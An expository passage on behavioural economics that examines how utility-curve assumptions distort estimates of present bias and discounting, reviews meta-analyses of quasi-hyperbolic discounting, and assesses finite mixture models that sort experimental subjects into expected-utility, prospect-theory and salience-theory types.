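Assuming the wrong utility curve can make an exponential discounter look hyperbolic. Consider a person who discounts at a constant 10% a year and has the CARA curve from the earlier coin-flip example, with a = 0.0206 per euro. To this person, 100 euros is worth as much as 76.51 euros now if it arrives in one year, 37.88 if it arrives in five and 19.91 if it arrives in ten. An analyst who assumes linear utility will calculate annual rates of 31%, 21% and 17.5%, which fall as the delay grows. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the first two amounts gives β = 0.91 and δ = 19%, although this person has no present bias.

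If the experimenter instead asks how much the same person would need later to give up 40 euros now, the error changes direction. The person needs 46.65 euros after one year or 113.77 after five. Those answers imply annual rates of 17% and 23%, so impatience appears to rise with delay.

If utility is a power function and there is no background consumption, ignoring its curvature exaggerates any present bias but doesn't create it where none exists. The β estimated from choices over money is then the true β raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, a true β of 0.95 looks like 0.90. Assuming too much curvature instead moves the estimate towards one.

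A fixed cost of waiting can also be mistaken for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone discounts exponentially but wants an extra 4 euros to accept any delay, perhaps because collecting the money later is a nuisance or because they don't quite trust the experimenter. This is equivalent to a β of 0.8 for a delayed payment of 20 euros, but 0.996 for one of 1,000 euros. Varying the size of the payments can therefore distinguish a fixed cost from a β. One experiment with 27 students did this and found a fixed cost of about 4 dollars on average, with little evidence of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Once the model included the cost, the data could not rule out either exponential or hyperbolic discounting. Andersen and colleagues point out that rounding answers to a whole dollar can have a similar effect when the sums are small.

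The problem is harder outside the laboratory, where the analyst sees neither the utilities nor a list of amounts. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies data on sequences of decisions, such as whether to have a mammogram this year. It assumes that people foresee their own present bias and that some variables affect their future prospects but not their current utility. Even then, more than one pair of β and δ, each with its own utility function, may explain the data perfectly.

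### How much present bias is left?

The 2014 Danish experiment was designed to test what a measured discount rate depends on. Delays between the two payments ran from two weeks to a year. About half the participants could receive the earlier payment on the same day. For the rest, both payments were pushed back by 30 days, which should remove present bias. Some participants chose between amounts starting at 1,500 kroner and others between amounts starting at 3,000, to reveal any fixed cost of delay.

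Andersen and colleagues expected to find substantial non-constant discounting and found almost none. They estimated β at 1.003, with a 95% interval from 0.992 to 1.014, and found no fixed cost. The results were the same when they looked only at delays of two weeks and one month, and when they assumed linear utility. The second check matters because the utility curve they estimated from gambles may have been too sharp, which could have hidden some present bias.

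With the simple hyperbolic formula, their estimated annual rate falls only from 9.25% for a one-day delay to 8.85% for a year. This is weak evidence against a larger decline, because the formula allows only a small one when the rate is low. Its annual rate is exp(k) − 1 for very short delays and k for a delay of one year, so a k of 0.089 allows a fall only from 9.3% to 8.9%. The stronger evidence comes from the quasi-hyperbolic and constant-sensitivity formulas, which could have shown a larger decline.

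Most earlier evidence for falling discount rates came from students, so Andersen and colleagues also tested 88 students in Copenhagen. The students' β was 0.986, with an interval from 0.966 to 1.006. The constant-sensitivity formula implied rates of 26% for a one-week delay and 6% for a one-year delay, but the estimates were too imprecise to reject exponential discounting. Another 28 people were certain to be paid for one of their choices, instead of having a 10% chance, and their β was 0.983 with a standard error of 0.013. These samples are too small to rule out some present bias.

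Many newer studies use a method that estimates curvature, discounting and present bias from the same choices. Andreoni and Sprenger, in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, introduced it partly because corrections based on separate tasks had produced extreme curvature. In a convex time budget, a person divides a sum between two dates, and each euro given up at the earlier date adds 1 + i euros at the later one. With power utility, no background consumption and dates k years apart, the best division satisfies

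log(later amount / sooner amount) = (1/ρ) × [log(1 + i) − k log(1 + δ) + log β]

where the last term appears only if the sooner date is today. The analyst changes one thing at a time. How strongly people respond to the interest rate reveals ρ, how they respond to the length of the delay reveals δ, and any shift when the sooner date becomes today reveals β.

The formula also explains why people in these experiments often put everything on one date. If ρ is 0.02, a 10% rise in 1 + i multiplies the ratio by more than 100. These all-or-nothing answers contain much less information about curvature than answers that split the amount between the dates.

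*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combines 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. About 77% were below one. The average was 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money (not significantly different from one) and 0.88 for effort, where people decide how much tedious work to do now and how much later. There were also signs that researchers had reported results showing present bias more readily than other results. Correcting for this left β close to one for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for effort.

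These averages also rest on assumptions. Four fifths of the estimates used CRRA utility, and in 59% of cases the analysts set background consumption to zero. As the first example showed, that choice can move a discount rate from 19% to 9.5%, but in this literature, estimating background consumption made little difference to β. Analysts estimate present bias from the difference between choices that include today and choices that don't, so an error that affects both equally will mostly cancel out.

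*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) finds somewhat more present bias in a larger set of 86 studies, which were not restricted to convex budgets. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimates β at 0.938 for money (95% interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards. Someone with linear utility wants about 7% more to accept even the shortest delay if their β is 0.938, and a third more if it is 0.75.

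Two features of the experiments probably account for part of the disagreement. One is when the "immediate" payment arrives. Many experimenters pay it some hours after the session, so that sooner and later payments are equally convenient. *How Soon is Now?* argues that this delay may hide present bias, and describes an experiment with 494 people in Kenya that varied whether same-day payments came straight after the session or at the close of the business day. The meta-analysis of convex budgets supports this argument, since estimates of β were lower in studies that paid by the end of the session than in those that promised payment only within the day.

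The other is the use of money. Present bias is a theory about when people enjoy things, and nobody has to spend money on the day it arrives. People who know they overspend might prefer to receive it later. So a β near one for money is compatible with strong present bias about food or work. Still, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income high school students in China, and students who showed more for one tended to show more for the other.

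The Danish result is good evidence that adults discount at a nearly constant rate when choosing between sizeable, well-guaranteed bank transfers, but it does little to show that present bias is rare in general.

### Does utility add up across dates?

Every calculation above values a series of payments by adding up the discounted utility of each one. This is a strong assumption. With ρ at 0.65, 130 kroner of background consumption and money spent on the day it arrives, the Danish estimates imply that 474 kroner today and another 474 tomorrow would be as good as 1,500 today, because each extra krone spent on the same day adds less utility. Anyone who could save some of the 1,500 until tomorrow would prefer it to the two smaller payments.

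One alternative model applies the utility curve to the running total of payments instead of to each payment separately, and discounts each increase in utility. Under this model, splitting a payment and delaying part of it never improves it. In the Sydney data, this model fitted better than the additive model with the same number of parameters. It raised the estimate of ρ for dated payments from 0.018 to 0.226 and lowered the estimated discount rate from 62.6% to 50.4%.

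Additivity also implies that people don't care how good and bad luck are combined across dates, as the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out. Consider two coin flips:

- Heads pays 100 euros today and 100 euros in a year, and tails pays nothing.
- Heads pays 100 euros today, and tails pays 100 euros in a year.

Each coin flip gives an even chance of 100 euros at each date. If utility adds up across dates and people maximize its expected value, both flips are worth ½(1 + D)u(100) + ½(1 + D)u(0), so everyone should be indifferent between them. A person who prefers the second flip, which rules out getting nothing at all, is correlation averse.

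Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, offered adult Danes lotteries over pairs of dated payments and found that they were correlation averse. Their model adds a second layer of curvature:

U = [D(t)u(x) + D(s)u(y)]^(1−η) / (1 − η)

Here x arrives at date t and y at date s. The parameter η (eta) is zero if utility is additive, and it is positive if the person is correlation averse.

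This could explain why gambles and dated payments seem to imply different utility curves. When the payments are certain, the outer layer doesn't affect which option is better, so choices depend only on the discount function and ρ. In a gamble with one payment date and no background consumption, both layers matter, and an analyst who assumes additivity will estimate a curvature of 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − η). A ρ of 0.018 and an η of 0.54 would reproduce both Sydney estimates. If the model is right, the utility function estimated from gambles is too curved to use for correcting discount rates, because part of its curvature comes from correlation aversion.

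But a preference for the second coin flip doesn't prove that this model is right, because the prediction of indifference also assumes expected utility. Suppose a person has linear utility, doesn't discount and gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.4. The first coin flip is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80 euros to them, while the second always pays 100, so they look correlation averse although their utility is additive. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) offers another explanation, in which the preference depends on how people divide their attention between dates. In that model, the same person can be correlation averse or correlation seeking, depending on one attention parameter.

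## What have mixture models found about who follows which theory?

Most of the estimates so far assume that everyone in a group follows the same theory. If some people maximize expected utility while others follow prospect theory, one set of prospect-theory parameters fitted to everyone may describe neither type. A finite mixture model does not require this assumption. The analyst picks a few theories, then estimates each theory's parameters together with the share of people, or of choices, that follow it.

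### Mixing over choices and mixing over people

Suppose the list contains expected utility and prospect theory. For the answer a person gave to question i, let Eᵢ be the probability that expected utility assigns to it, given trial parameters and a noise rule, and let Pᵢ be the probability under prospect theory. Let m be the share of expected utility. If any single choice may follow either theory, the log-likelihood is

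log L = sum over all choices of log[mEᵢ + (1 − m)Pᵢ]

If each person sticks to one theory throughout, it is

log L = sum over all people of log[m × (product of the person's Eᵢ) + (1 − m) × (product of the person's Pᵢ)]

In *Mixture models*, Bland calls a model dichotomous if it assumes each person follows a single theory, and a toolbox if it lets people switch theories between choices.

Suppose someone answers two questions. Expected utility gives their answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and prospect theory gives them 0.3 and 0.8. With m at one half, mixing over choices gives a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Mixing over people gives ½ × 0.18 + ½ × 0.24 = 0.21, which is lower because the person must follow one theory for both answers. The meaning of m also differs between the two models. In the person-level model, an m of one half means that half the people always follow expected utility.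 In the choice-level model, it could also mean that everyone follows expected utility half the time.

After fitting a person-level model, the analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that a particular person belongs to the expected-utility type:

posterior = m × (product of Eᵢ) / [m × (product of Eᵢ) + (1 − m) × (product of Pᵢ)]

Small differences in fit can make a person's assignment to a theory almost certain after enough answers. Suppose expected utility gives each of a person's answers a probability of 0.6 and prospect theory gives each 0.5. Starting from even odds, the posterior probability of expected utility is 55% after one answer, 86% after ten and 99.6% after thirty, even though expected utility predicts each answer only slightly better than a coin toss. A posterior near 0 or 1 therefore means that one theory on the list fits the person's answers clearly better than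 the other. It doesn't establish that the types are real, which the next section discusses.

Analysts often estimate mixture models by alternating between two steps. They use the current parameters to compute the posterior probability that each person follows each theory, then refit each theory to all the answers, weighting each person's answers by the probability that the person follows that theory. Prospect theory's parameters therefore come mainly from the people it fits best.

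### When prospect theory need not explain everything

Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, mixed over choices. They gave 158 people at the University of Central Florida 60 pairs of gambles each and obtained 9,311 choices after dropping the few answers of "indifferent". The subjects faced one of three frames:

- 63 people saw only gains, with prizes of $0, $5, $10 and $15.
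- 58 people received $15 at the start and then saw only losses, from $15 down to nothing, so they could end up with the same amounts as the first group.
- 37 people received $8 and saw mixed gambles, with outcomes of −$8, −$3, $3 and $8.

In their version of expected utility, people care about the prize plus the starting sum, so the gain and loss frames should produce the same choices. In their version of prospect theory, people count gains and losses from the starting sum. These are the estimates when each theory has to explain all the choices alone, and when the two share them:

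| | Each theory alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility: exponent r | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Prospect theory: exponent for gains α | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Prospect theory: exponent for losses β | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Loss-aversion coefficient λ | 1.38 | 5.78 |
| Weighting parameter γ (1 means no weighting) | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Share of expected utility | – | 0.55 |

The 95% interval for the share runs from 0.41 to 0.69, so the data are consistent with an even split. When prospect theory is fitted alone, it looks a lot like expected utility, with λ only just significantly above 1 and γ not significantly different from 1. In the mixture, both clearly differ from 1, probably because choices made in line with expected utility no longer pull the prospect-theory parameters towards it. λ quadrupled even though the mixture kept the restrictive weighting function that Booij and colleagues blamed for the low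 loss aversion in this dataset.

The estimate of 5.78 is imprecise, though, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 9.0. The two exponents also differ, so the ratio of a loss to a gain varies with the amount, and 5.78 applies only at one dollar. At the amounts in the mixed gambles, the mixture estimates imply a ratio of about 4.1 for $3 and 3.1 for $8. Both are still well above the 1.4 that the single-theory estimates imply for either amount.

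Part of the increase in λ may also have little to do with disliking losses. Harrison and Rutström fixed the amount of noise in advance, so in gambles with only losses, λ determines how consistently the model predicts people will choose, because a larger λ widens every gap in value. In the single-theory fit, losing $15 is 5.4 units worse than losing $5. With β at 0.31 and λ still at 1.38, the gap would be only 0.9 units, and the model would predict very erratic choices. Raising λ to 5.78 widens the gap to 3.9 units. More people saw gambles with only losses than mixed gambles, so how consistently they chose in the loss-only gambles could have strongly influenced λ.

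Harrison and Rutström also let the parameters and the share depend on personal characteristics. The odds that expected utility applied were about a fifth as high for women as for otherwise similar men. The coefficients for ethnic groups were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the differences between groups looked striking in their graphs.

They let the same person follow expected utility in one question and prospect theory in the next, rather than sorting people into types, because earlier research had found that expected utility describes some kinds of choice better than others.

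### A field study in three countries

*Choice Under Uncertainty in Developing Countries* (Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor, 2005) applied a choice-level mixture model to the choices of 531 people in poor communities in India, Ethiopia and Uganda. Each person made eight choices between gambles, all over gains and for sums large relative to local incomes. The estimated share of choices explained by expected utility was 46%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 56%, although the paper's abstract gives the share as just over 50%. The share was 35% in India, 51% in Uganda and 57% in Ethiopia. By contrast, an earlier analysis of these experiments had concluded that models for developing countries should replace expected utility with a version of prospect theory.

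Here too, the estimates changed when both theories were fitted together in a mixture model. Fitted alone, expected utility gave a utility parameter ρ of 0.54, and prospect theory gave 0.46 with the usual weighting function and somewhat more with other functions. In the mixture, ρ was 0.80 for expected utility and −0.20 for prospect theory, so the prospect-theory utility curve switched from risk averse to risk seeking.

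These choices were not necessarily reckless, because the same estimates imply that people gave much too little weight to the chance of a good outcome, which made them more cautious and offset some of the curve's effect. Harrison and colleagues suggest that drought may have made people pessimistic, or that some distrusted the dice.

They also suggest that the result may be an artifact of the model. Their basic mixture gives every expected-utility choice the same ρ. If those choices are mostly cautious, the model has to attribute the bold ones to prospect theory, whatever process produced them. Adding personal characteristics allows for some variation within each theory, but little of it can be estimated from eight choices per person.

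### Sorting people

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) used mixture models to classify people in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one, all with real gains and losses. In all three, about 80% of people weighted probabilities non-linearly, as in prospect theory. The other 20% weighted them almost linearly and behaved essentially as if they were maximizing the average payout. Nearly everyone's posterior probability of belonging to a given group was close to 0 or 1.

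In *Mixture models of choice under risk*, Conte, Hey and Moffatt (2009) found a similar split with far more data per person. They used the data that Wilcox examined for noise, from Hey's experiment in which 53 students at the University of York answered 100 questions on each of five days. They compared expected utility with rank-dependent utility. Harrison and Rutström had tied differences between people to recorded characteristics such as age and sex. Conte and colleagues instead let risk aversion vary among people of the same type without tying it to such characteristics, and did the same with the weighting parameter among rank-dependent people. They calculated each person's likelihood by averaging over the possible values of these parameters.

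They fitted the model with two utility curves and two weighting functions. Quiggin's weighting function can overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The other function, a power of the probability, can only overweight all probabilities or underweight all of them.

| Utility | Weighting function | Share of rank-dependent people | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA | Quiggin | 80% | −6,716 |
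| CRRA | power | 59% | −6,773 |
| CARA | Quiggin | 75% | −7,286 |
| CARA | power | 70% | −7,419 |

In every version, the mixture fitted significantly better than either theory alone, but the share of expected-utility people ranged from 20% to 41%, depending on the formulas. A plausible reason is that the power function badly fits people who overweight long shots and underweight near-certainties, so they may look more like expected-utility maximizers with a lot of noise. Conte and colleagues prefer the first row because it has the highest likelihood, although formal tests did not find it significantly better than the others. The share estimated earlier for the Ioannina students also depended heavily on the noise curve.

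Even the 80% share for rank-dependent utility overstates how many people depart noticeably from expected utility. The estimated weighting parameter varies widely among the rank-dependent students, and for some it is close to 1, where the two theories coincide. The posterior probability of following rank-dependent utility was nevertheless close to 0 or 1 for all but one student.

### A half share, and no loss aversion

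In *Detecting Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes with Mixed Gambles*, Santos-Pinto, Bruhin and colleagues (2014) wanted a task short enough to add to other experiments. They asked 109 students in Zurich to accept or reject 30 gambles, each with one gain and one loss. The gambles came in three lists of ten. In one list the loss was large but unlikely, in another the odds were even, and in the third the gain was large but unlikely. The three lists had the same average payouts, which were positive for the first five gambles in each list.

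The average student accepted 3.7 gambles when there was a small chance of a large loss, 5.3 at even odds, and 6.9 when there was a small chance of a large gain. We would expect this pattern from people who overweight small probabilities. However, the mixture model put only about half of the students in that group. It classified 52 or 53 students as expected-utility maximizers, depending on the version of the model, and hardly any students were borderline.

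Santos-Pinto and colleagues chose between models using a criterion that rewards good fit and penalizes extra parameters and unclear assignments of people to types. The penalty for unclear assignment is proportional, for each person, to −Σ τ log τ, where τ is the posterior probability of each type. It is zero if one type has probability 1, and largest if all types are equally likely. By this criterion, every mixture beat the corresponding single-theory model. For the students who departed from expected utility, models with a reference point did better than models without one.

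Those students showed no loss aversion, as λ was slightly below 1 in the best-fitting version of prospect theory. This conflicts with what Harrison and Rutström found when they separated out the choices that fit expected utility. Santos-Pinto and colleagues used exponential utility and estimated the amount of noise, so neither of the two problems with the 5.78 estimate applies to theirs. But the students received enough money to cover the largest possible loss, and may have treated it as a windfall. The experimenters tried to prevent this by emailing them a week earlier that they would receive the money and had a 90% chance of keeping it, but it is hard to know whether the email worked.

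### Three types and a prediction

The studies above either used a version of probability weighting to model everyone who departs from expected utility, or tried the alternatives one at a time. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) includes both prospect theory and salience theory in the same mixture. Salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012, holds that people comparing two gambles pay most attention to the circumstances in which the payoffs differ most strikingly. The value of a gamble then depends on the gamble it is compared with, whereas in prospect theory it does not.

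The experiment used versions of a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one of them, subjects chose between two gambles:

- X pays 2,500 points with probability 33%, z points with probability 66%, and nothing with probability 1%.
- Y pays 2,400 points with probability 34% and z points with probability 66%.

Most people choose Y when z is 2,400, because Y is then certain, but they choose X when z is zero. Under expected utility theory, z cannot affect the choice, because both gambles offer the same 66% chance of z. Prospect theory can explain the switch, because people overweight the 1% chance of getting nothing when the alternative is a sure thing.

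Salience theory can explain the switch only if a separate draw decides each gamble. With separate draws and z at zero, the most striking possibility is that X pays 2,500 and Y pays nothing, which favours X. That combination cannot happen if one draw decides both gambles. The most striking possibility is then the 1% chance that X pays nothing and Y pays 2,400. This is true for both values of z, so the theory predicts the same choice in both cases.

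Each of the 283 students in Lausanne made at least 84 choices, covering both kinds of draw. They switched in the expected direction in 28% of possible cases with separate draws and in 17% with a single draw. After subtracting switches in the opposite direction, which none of the three theories predicts, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto found that switching was about twice as common with separate draws as with a single draw. No single theory accounts for both results, because salience theory cannot explain why people still switched with a single draw, and prospect theory cannot explain why they did so less often than with separate draws.

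The person-level mixture assigned 38% of students to prospect theory, 34% to salience theory and 28% to expected utility, again with few borderline cases. The expected-utility students were nearly risk neutral, with a ρ of 0.08. They were also the hardest to predict: their fitted model predicted 64% of their choices correctly, compared with 61% for a rule that picks the higher average payout. The fitted models for the other two types predicted 76% and 83% of choices correctly.

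The same students then did a task that was not used in the estimation. They chose between a safer and a riskier gamble in six pairs, and later stated a certainty equivalent for each gamble separately. People often choose the safer gamble but put a higher value on the riskier one. Salience theory allows such preference reversals, because people compare a gamble with something different when they see it alone than when they see it in a pair. Expected utility and standard prospect theory allow them only as mistakes.

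The salience types reversed their preferences roughly 1.5 times as often as the others. This is the best evidence in these studies that type assignments reflect more than a good fit to one set of questions. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the salience types had been the most predictable group in the main experiment. The test is less useful for distinguishing expected utility types from prospect theory types, since both theories predict no reversals.

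### Comparing the shares

| Study | Choices | Mixing over | Estimated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and Rutström | 158 people, 60 each; gains, losses or both | choices | 55% expected utility, 45% prospect theory |
| Harrison and colleagues | 531 people, 8 each; gains | choices | 46% expected utility, 54% prospect theory |
| Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper | three experiments; gains and losses | people | 20% near-linear weighting, 80% non-linear |
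| Conte and colleagues | 53 people, 500 each; gains | people | 20% expected utility, 80% rank-dependent utility (59–80% across formulas) |
| Santos-Pinto and colleagues | 109 people, 30 each; mixed gambles | people | about half expected utility, half prospect theory or salience theory |
| Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto | 283 people, 84 or 93 each; gains | people | 28% expected utility, 38% prospect theory, 34% salience theory |

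The estimated share of people who follow expected utility ranges from a fifth to just over a half across studies. Santos-Pinto and colleagues attribute their high figure to their simple task, because accepting or rejecting a gamble with two outcomes is easier than choosing between two gambles with three outcomes each. They may be right, but the studies also differ in their formulas, noise rules and stakes, and changing the formulas alone moved the share by 21 percentage points in the York data.

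People classified as expected-utility types also behaved differently across samples. Those in Switzerland and China were close to risk neutral, while the typical one in York was strongly risk averse, with an exponent of about 0.47. The six shares in the table are therefore not estimates of one fixed proportion of the population.

### Why their authors favour mixtures

Harrison and Rutström object to choosing a single theory to explain all the data. A standard test for choosing between two models overwhelmingly favored prospect theory over expected utility, yet the mixture model assigned about half of the same choices to each. They argue that the share of choices assigned to a theory is a better measure of its support. Their case is weakened by the mixture's own result on the same test, where its advantage over prospect theory alone was far from significant. The York data provide firmer support,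 since the mixture's improvement over either theory was large and significant.

Another argument for mixture models is that they describe differences between people with few parameters. Fitting a separate model to each person takes many answers and risks mistaking noise for preference, while fitting one model to everyone ignores clear differences. A mixture needs only one set of parameters for each type, or a distribution of them, and its posteriors still give some information about individuals. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto add that how a market or a jury behaves may depend on its mix of types, which a model of the average person cannot represent.

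Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor point out that the profits of a microcredit scheme can depend on whether its borrowers maximize expected utility or weight probabilities as in prospect theory. If a village has both kinds of borrower, a scheme designed for one kind will suit only some of its customers.

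## When can a mixture model separate rival theories?

A mixture model divides people or choices among the theories the analyst lists, even if the right one is missing. It can therefore split one perfectly consistent person's answers into two types.

### Two types from one person

Take the person from earlier examples who has CARA utility with a = 0.0206 per euro. This person values a coin flip for 40 euros or nothing at 16 euros, and a coin flip for 400 euros or nothing at about 33.60. An analyst who assumes CRRA needs a ρ of about 0.24 to explain the 16 euros and about 0.72 to explain the 33.60. Suppose the person answers four questions without error:

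| Question | The person takes | CRRA with ρ = 0.24 | CRRA with ρ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €18, or a coin flip for €40 | the €18 | the €18 | the €18 |
| €14, or a coin flip for €40 | the coin flip | the coin flip | the €14 |
| €38, or a coin flip for €400 | the €38 | the coin flip | the €38 |
| €30, or a coin flip for €400 | the coin flip | the coin flip | the coin flip |

Each CRRA type mispredicts one of the four answers. A choice-level mixture with equal shares and almost no noise gives the answers probabilities of 1, ½, ½ and 1, so its likelihood is 0.25. A single CRRA type with contextual noise fits best with a ρ of about 0.55 and nearly random choices, and its likelihood is 0.066. If the person answers the four questions 25 times, the mixture's log-likelihood is 33 points higher with only two more parameters, so the analyst would report two types by any usual criterion.

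A mixture over people has the same problem. Suppose 200 people all have this utility curve, and the experimenter gives half of them the 40-euro questions and the other half the 400-euro questions. A person-level CRRA mixture will then fit every answer perfectly and assign everyone to a type with near certainty, even though the two groups differ only in which questions they answered. Most of the studies in the previous section reported posteriors close to 0 or 1, but such posteriors are weaker evidence for the studies' types than they seem.

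### Loss aversion inside a type

The parameters of a type can mislead as well. In Harrison and Rutström's mixture, λ was 5.78, compared with 1.38 when prospect theory had to explain every choice. But the mixture's exponents were 0.614 for gains and 0.312 for losses, and when the exponents differ, λ depends on the unit of money. Each column below describes one set of preferences in three units:

| Unit | λ, prospect theory alone | λ, mixture |
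|---|---|---|
| Cents | 1.3 | 23 |
| Dollars | 1.38 | 5.78 |
| Tens of dollars | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The estimate of λ would have doubled in the mixture with money measured in tens of dollars, but risen about eighteenfold with money measured in cents.

Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, describe simulations in which Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers generated artificial answers from Tversky and Kahneman's published parameters, including equal exponents for gains and losses, and then tried to recover those parameters. Their estimate of λ was too low, and their estimated exponent for gains was well below the one for losses. Utility that flattens faster for gains than for losses also makes people reluctant to accept mixed gambles, so unequal exponents can account for some of the reluctance that would otherwise be attributed to λ. In Harrison and Rutström's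 mixture, the exponent for gains is higher than the one for losses and λ is high, which is consistent with the same trade-off in the opposite direction.

### Can the data reveal how many types there are?

In statistics more generally, analysts often estimate the number of types from the data. They assume that the data come from a mixture of k members of some family of distributions, such as the normal distributions. They give every positive whole number k some prior probability and update with Bayes' rule. If the data do come from such a mixture, the posterior concentrates on the true k as the data accumulate.

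Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, prove that this fails if the family is even slightly wrong. If the true distribution is not a finite mixture of members of the family, then for every finite k,

P(k types | N observations) → 0 as N → ∞

With enough data, the analyst will reject two types, then three, then any other number. The theorem has four conditions:

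- Mixtures from the family can come as close as one likes to the true distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the prior gives some probability to mixtures that close.
- A small change in a type's parameters changes its distribution only slightly.
- Two different mixtures never produce the same distribution of data. Cai and colleagues call this mixture-identifiability.
- If a type's parameters run off to extremes, its distribution becomes either extremely flat or extremely concentrated.

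The proof first shows that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures close to the true distribution. It then shows that, for every k, mixtures with at most k types stay at least some minimum distance from that distribution, so their posterior probability goes to zero.

Setting a maximum number of types doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum, so an analyst who allows up to three types and finds three may have learned little about the true number. When they fitted normal mixtures to gene-expression data, the estimated number of types looked precise at any given sample size but rose as they added data.

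In practice the consequences may be milder. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, found in simulations that assuming the wrong family can inflate the number of types considerably, but that analysts can often still interpret the results. A mixture can also describe the overall distribution well while getting the number of types wrong, so the error matters less to someone who only wants predictions.

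The theorem doesn't carry over directly to choice experiments. With ten questions that each have two possible answers, a person's answers form one of 1,024 patterns, so 1,023 numbers describe any distribution of answers. A mixture can have far more parameters than that, so different mixtures must sometimes produce the same data, and the identifiability condition fails. For example, if there is only one question and 60% of answers favour the gamble, there may be one type who takes it 60% of the time, or two types, one who always takes it and one who never does.

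The condition about closeness can fail too. In the four-question example, no mixture of CRRA types with contextual noise can reach a likelihood above 0.25, however many types it has. Any such type is at least as likely to accept 14 euros instead of the flip for 40 as to accept 38 euros instead of the flip for 400, but the person accepts the 38 euros and refuses the 14. The best number of types therefore stays at two instead of growing without limit. For choice data, the theorem is only a warning that such growth can happen. The extra types in the theorem, like the false second type, make up for an error in the assumed formula.

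### How many answers does it take to classify one person?

Even if the list of theories is right, a person may answer too few questions to show which theory they follow. In *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, Monroe (2018) measured this problem with 80 pairs of gambles that Harrison and Ng had used in a study of insurance. Monroe simulated 250,000 people who maximize expected utility and 250,000 who follow rank-dependent utility, with a wide range of parameters. Monroe then fitted both theories to each person's 80 answers and labelled the person rank-dependent only if a test at the 5% level rejected linear probability weights.

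Monroe then worked out the results for a population with parameters close to those estimated from Harrison and Ng's students. To see what more data would achieve, Monroe had the simulated people answer the same 80 questions several times:

| Choices per person | Expected-utility people labelled correctly | Rank-dependent people labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 88% | 38% |
| 400 | 95% | 75% |
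| 560 | 95% | 84% |
| 1,040 | 95% | 93% |

With 80 choices, the procedure missed the probability weighting of more than 60% of rank-dependent people. Detecting it at least 80% of the time, the usual standard, would take between 400 and 560 choices. The York students made 500 each, but the other experiments in the previous section's table used far fewer.

*Statistical Power and the Individual Level Estimation of Risk Preferences* (Monroe, 2019) uses a Bayesian analysis to show that the probability that a label is correct also depends on how common each type is. Suppose 80% of people are rank-dependent, as Conte and colleagues estimated for York. With the error rates for 80 choices, the procedure would label about 67% of people as expected-utility maximizers, and roughly three quarters of those labels would be wrong. If the population were evenly split, about 41% of the expected-utility labels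 would be wrong.

*The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation* (Monroe, 2020) also found error rates far above accepted levels on a second set of questions, from Hey and Orme's experiment. The error rates depended on the choice of test. One simulated person gives a 10% chance a weight below 0.01. The Wald test, which divides the estimated departure from linear weighting by its standard error, missed this person's probability weighting 93% of the time on Hey and Orme's questions and 90% of the time on Harrison and Ng's. A supplement instead used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the two theories fit, and the failure rates fell to 30% and 53%. Even with this better test, expected-utility people received the wrong label more often than the intended 5%, and often more than 10% of the time.

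### The case for three types

The Lausanne experiment used a mixture model to sort students into expected utility, prospect theory and salience theory types, and simulations suggest that the model can separate these types reliably. Bruhin and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each of several scenarios and fitted the model to each dataset. When the artificial types resembled those in the real data, the model classified more than 99% of people correctly. In the hardest scenario, where the prospect theory and salience theory types barely differed from expected utility, it still classified at least 93% of each type correctly.

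They also deliberately violated some of the model's assumptions. When a person's errors were strongly correlated from one choice to the next, the model still labeled at least 96% of each type correctly. When parameters varied among people of the same type, it labeled at least 95% of each type correctly, and the estimated shares were off by less than two percentage points.

These results probably differ from Monroe's for at least two reasons. Monroe's procedure estimates several parameters from one person's 80 answers, whereas the mixture estimates each type's parameters from thousands of answers by many people. The three theories also disagree on many of the Lausanne questions, because the experiment was designed around Allais's puzzle.

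But every artificial person in the Lausanne simulations followed one of the three theories, with the same formula that the analysts later fitted. The simulations therefore test whether the mixture model can find real types, but give little evidence about whether it would also find spurious ones. To test that, one could simulate a population that follows a single theory other than these three and count the types the model finds.

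The labels seem to deserve some caution, because the types they described changed when Bruhin and colleagues removed salience theory from the list. With only two theories, the mixture assigned 35% of the students to expected utility and 65% to prospect theory. The expected-utility type's ρ rose from 0.08, which is nearly risk neutral, to 0.875, which is close to the curvature of the salience type in the three-theory model. The 99 students labelled expected utility in the two-theory model were probably mostly the 95 who had been salience types, while most of the original 80 expected-utility students moved to prospect theory. The three-theory model fits a wider range of behaviour, but its labels could change in the same way if someone added a fourth theory.

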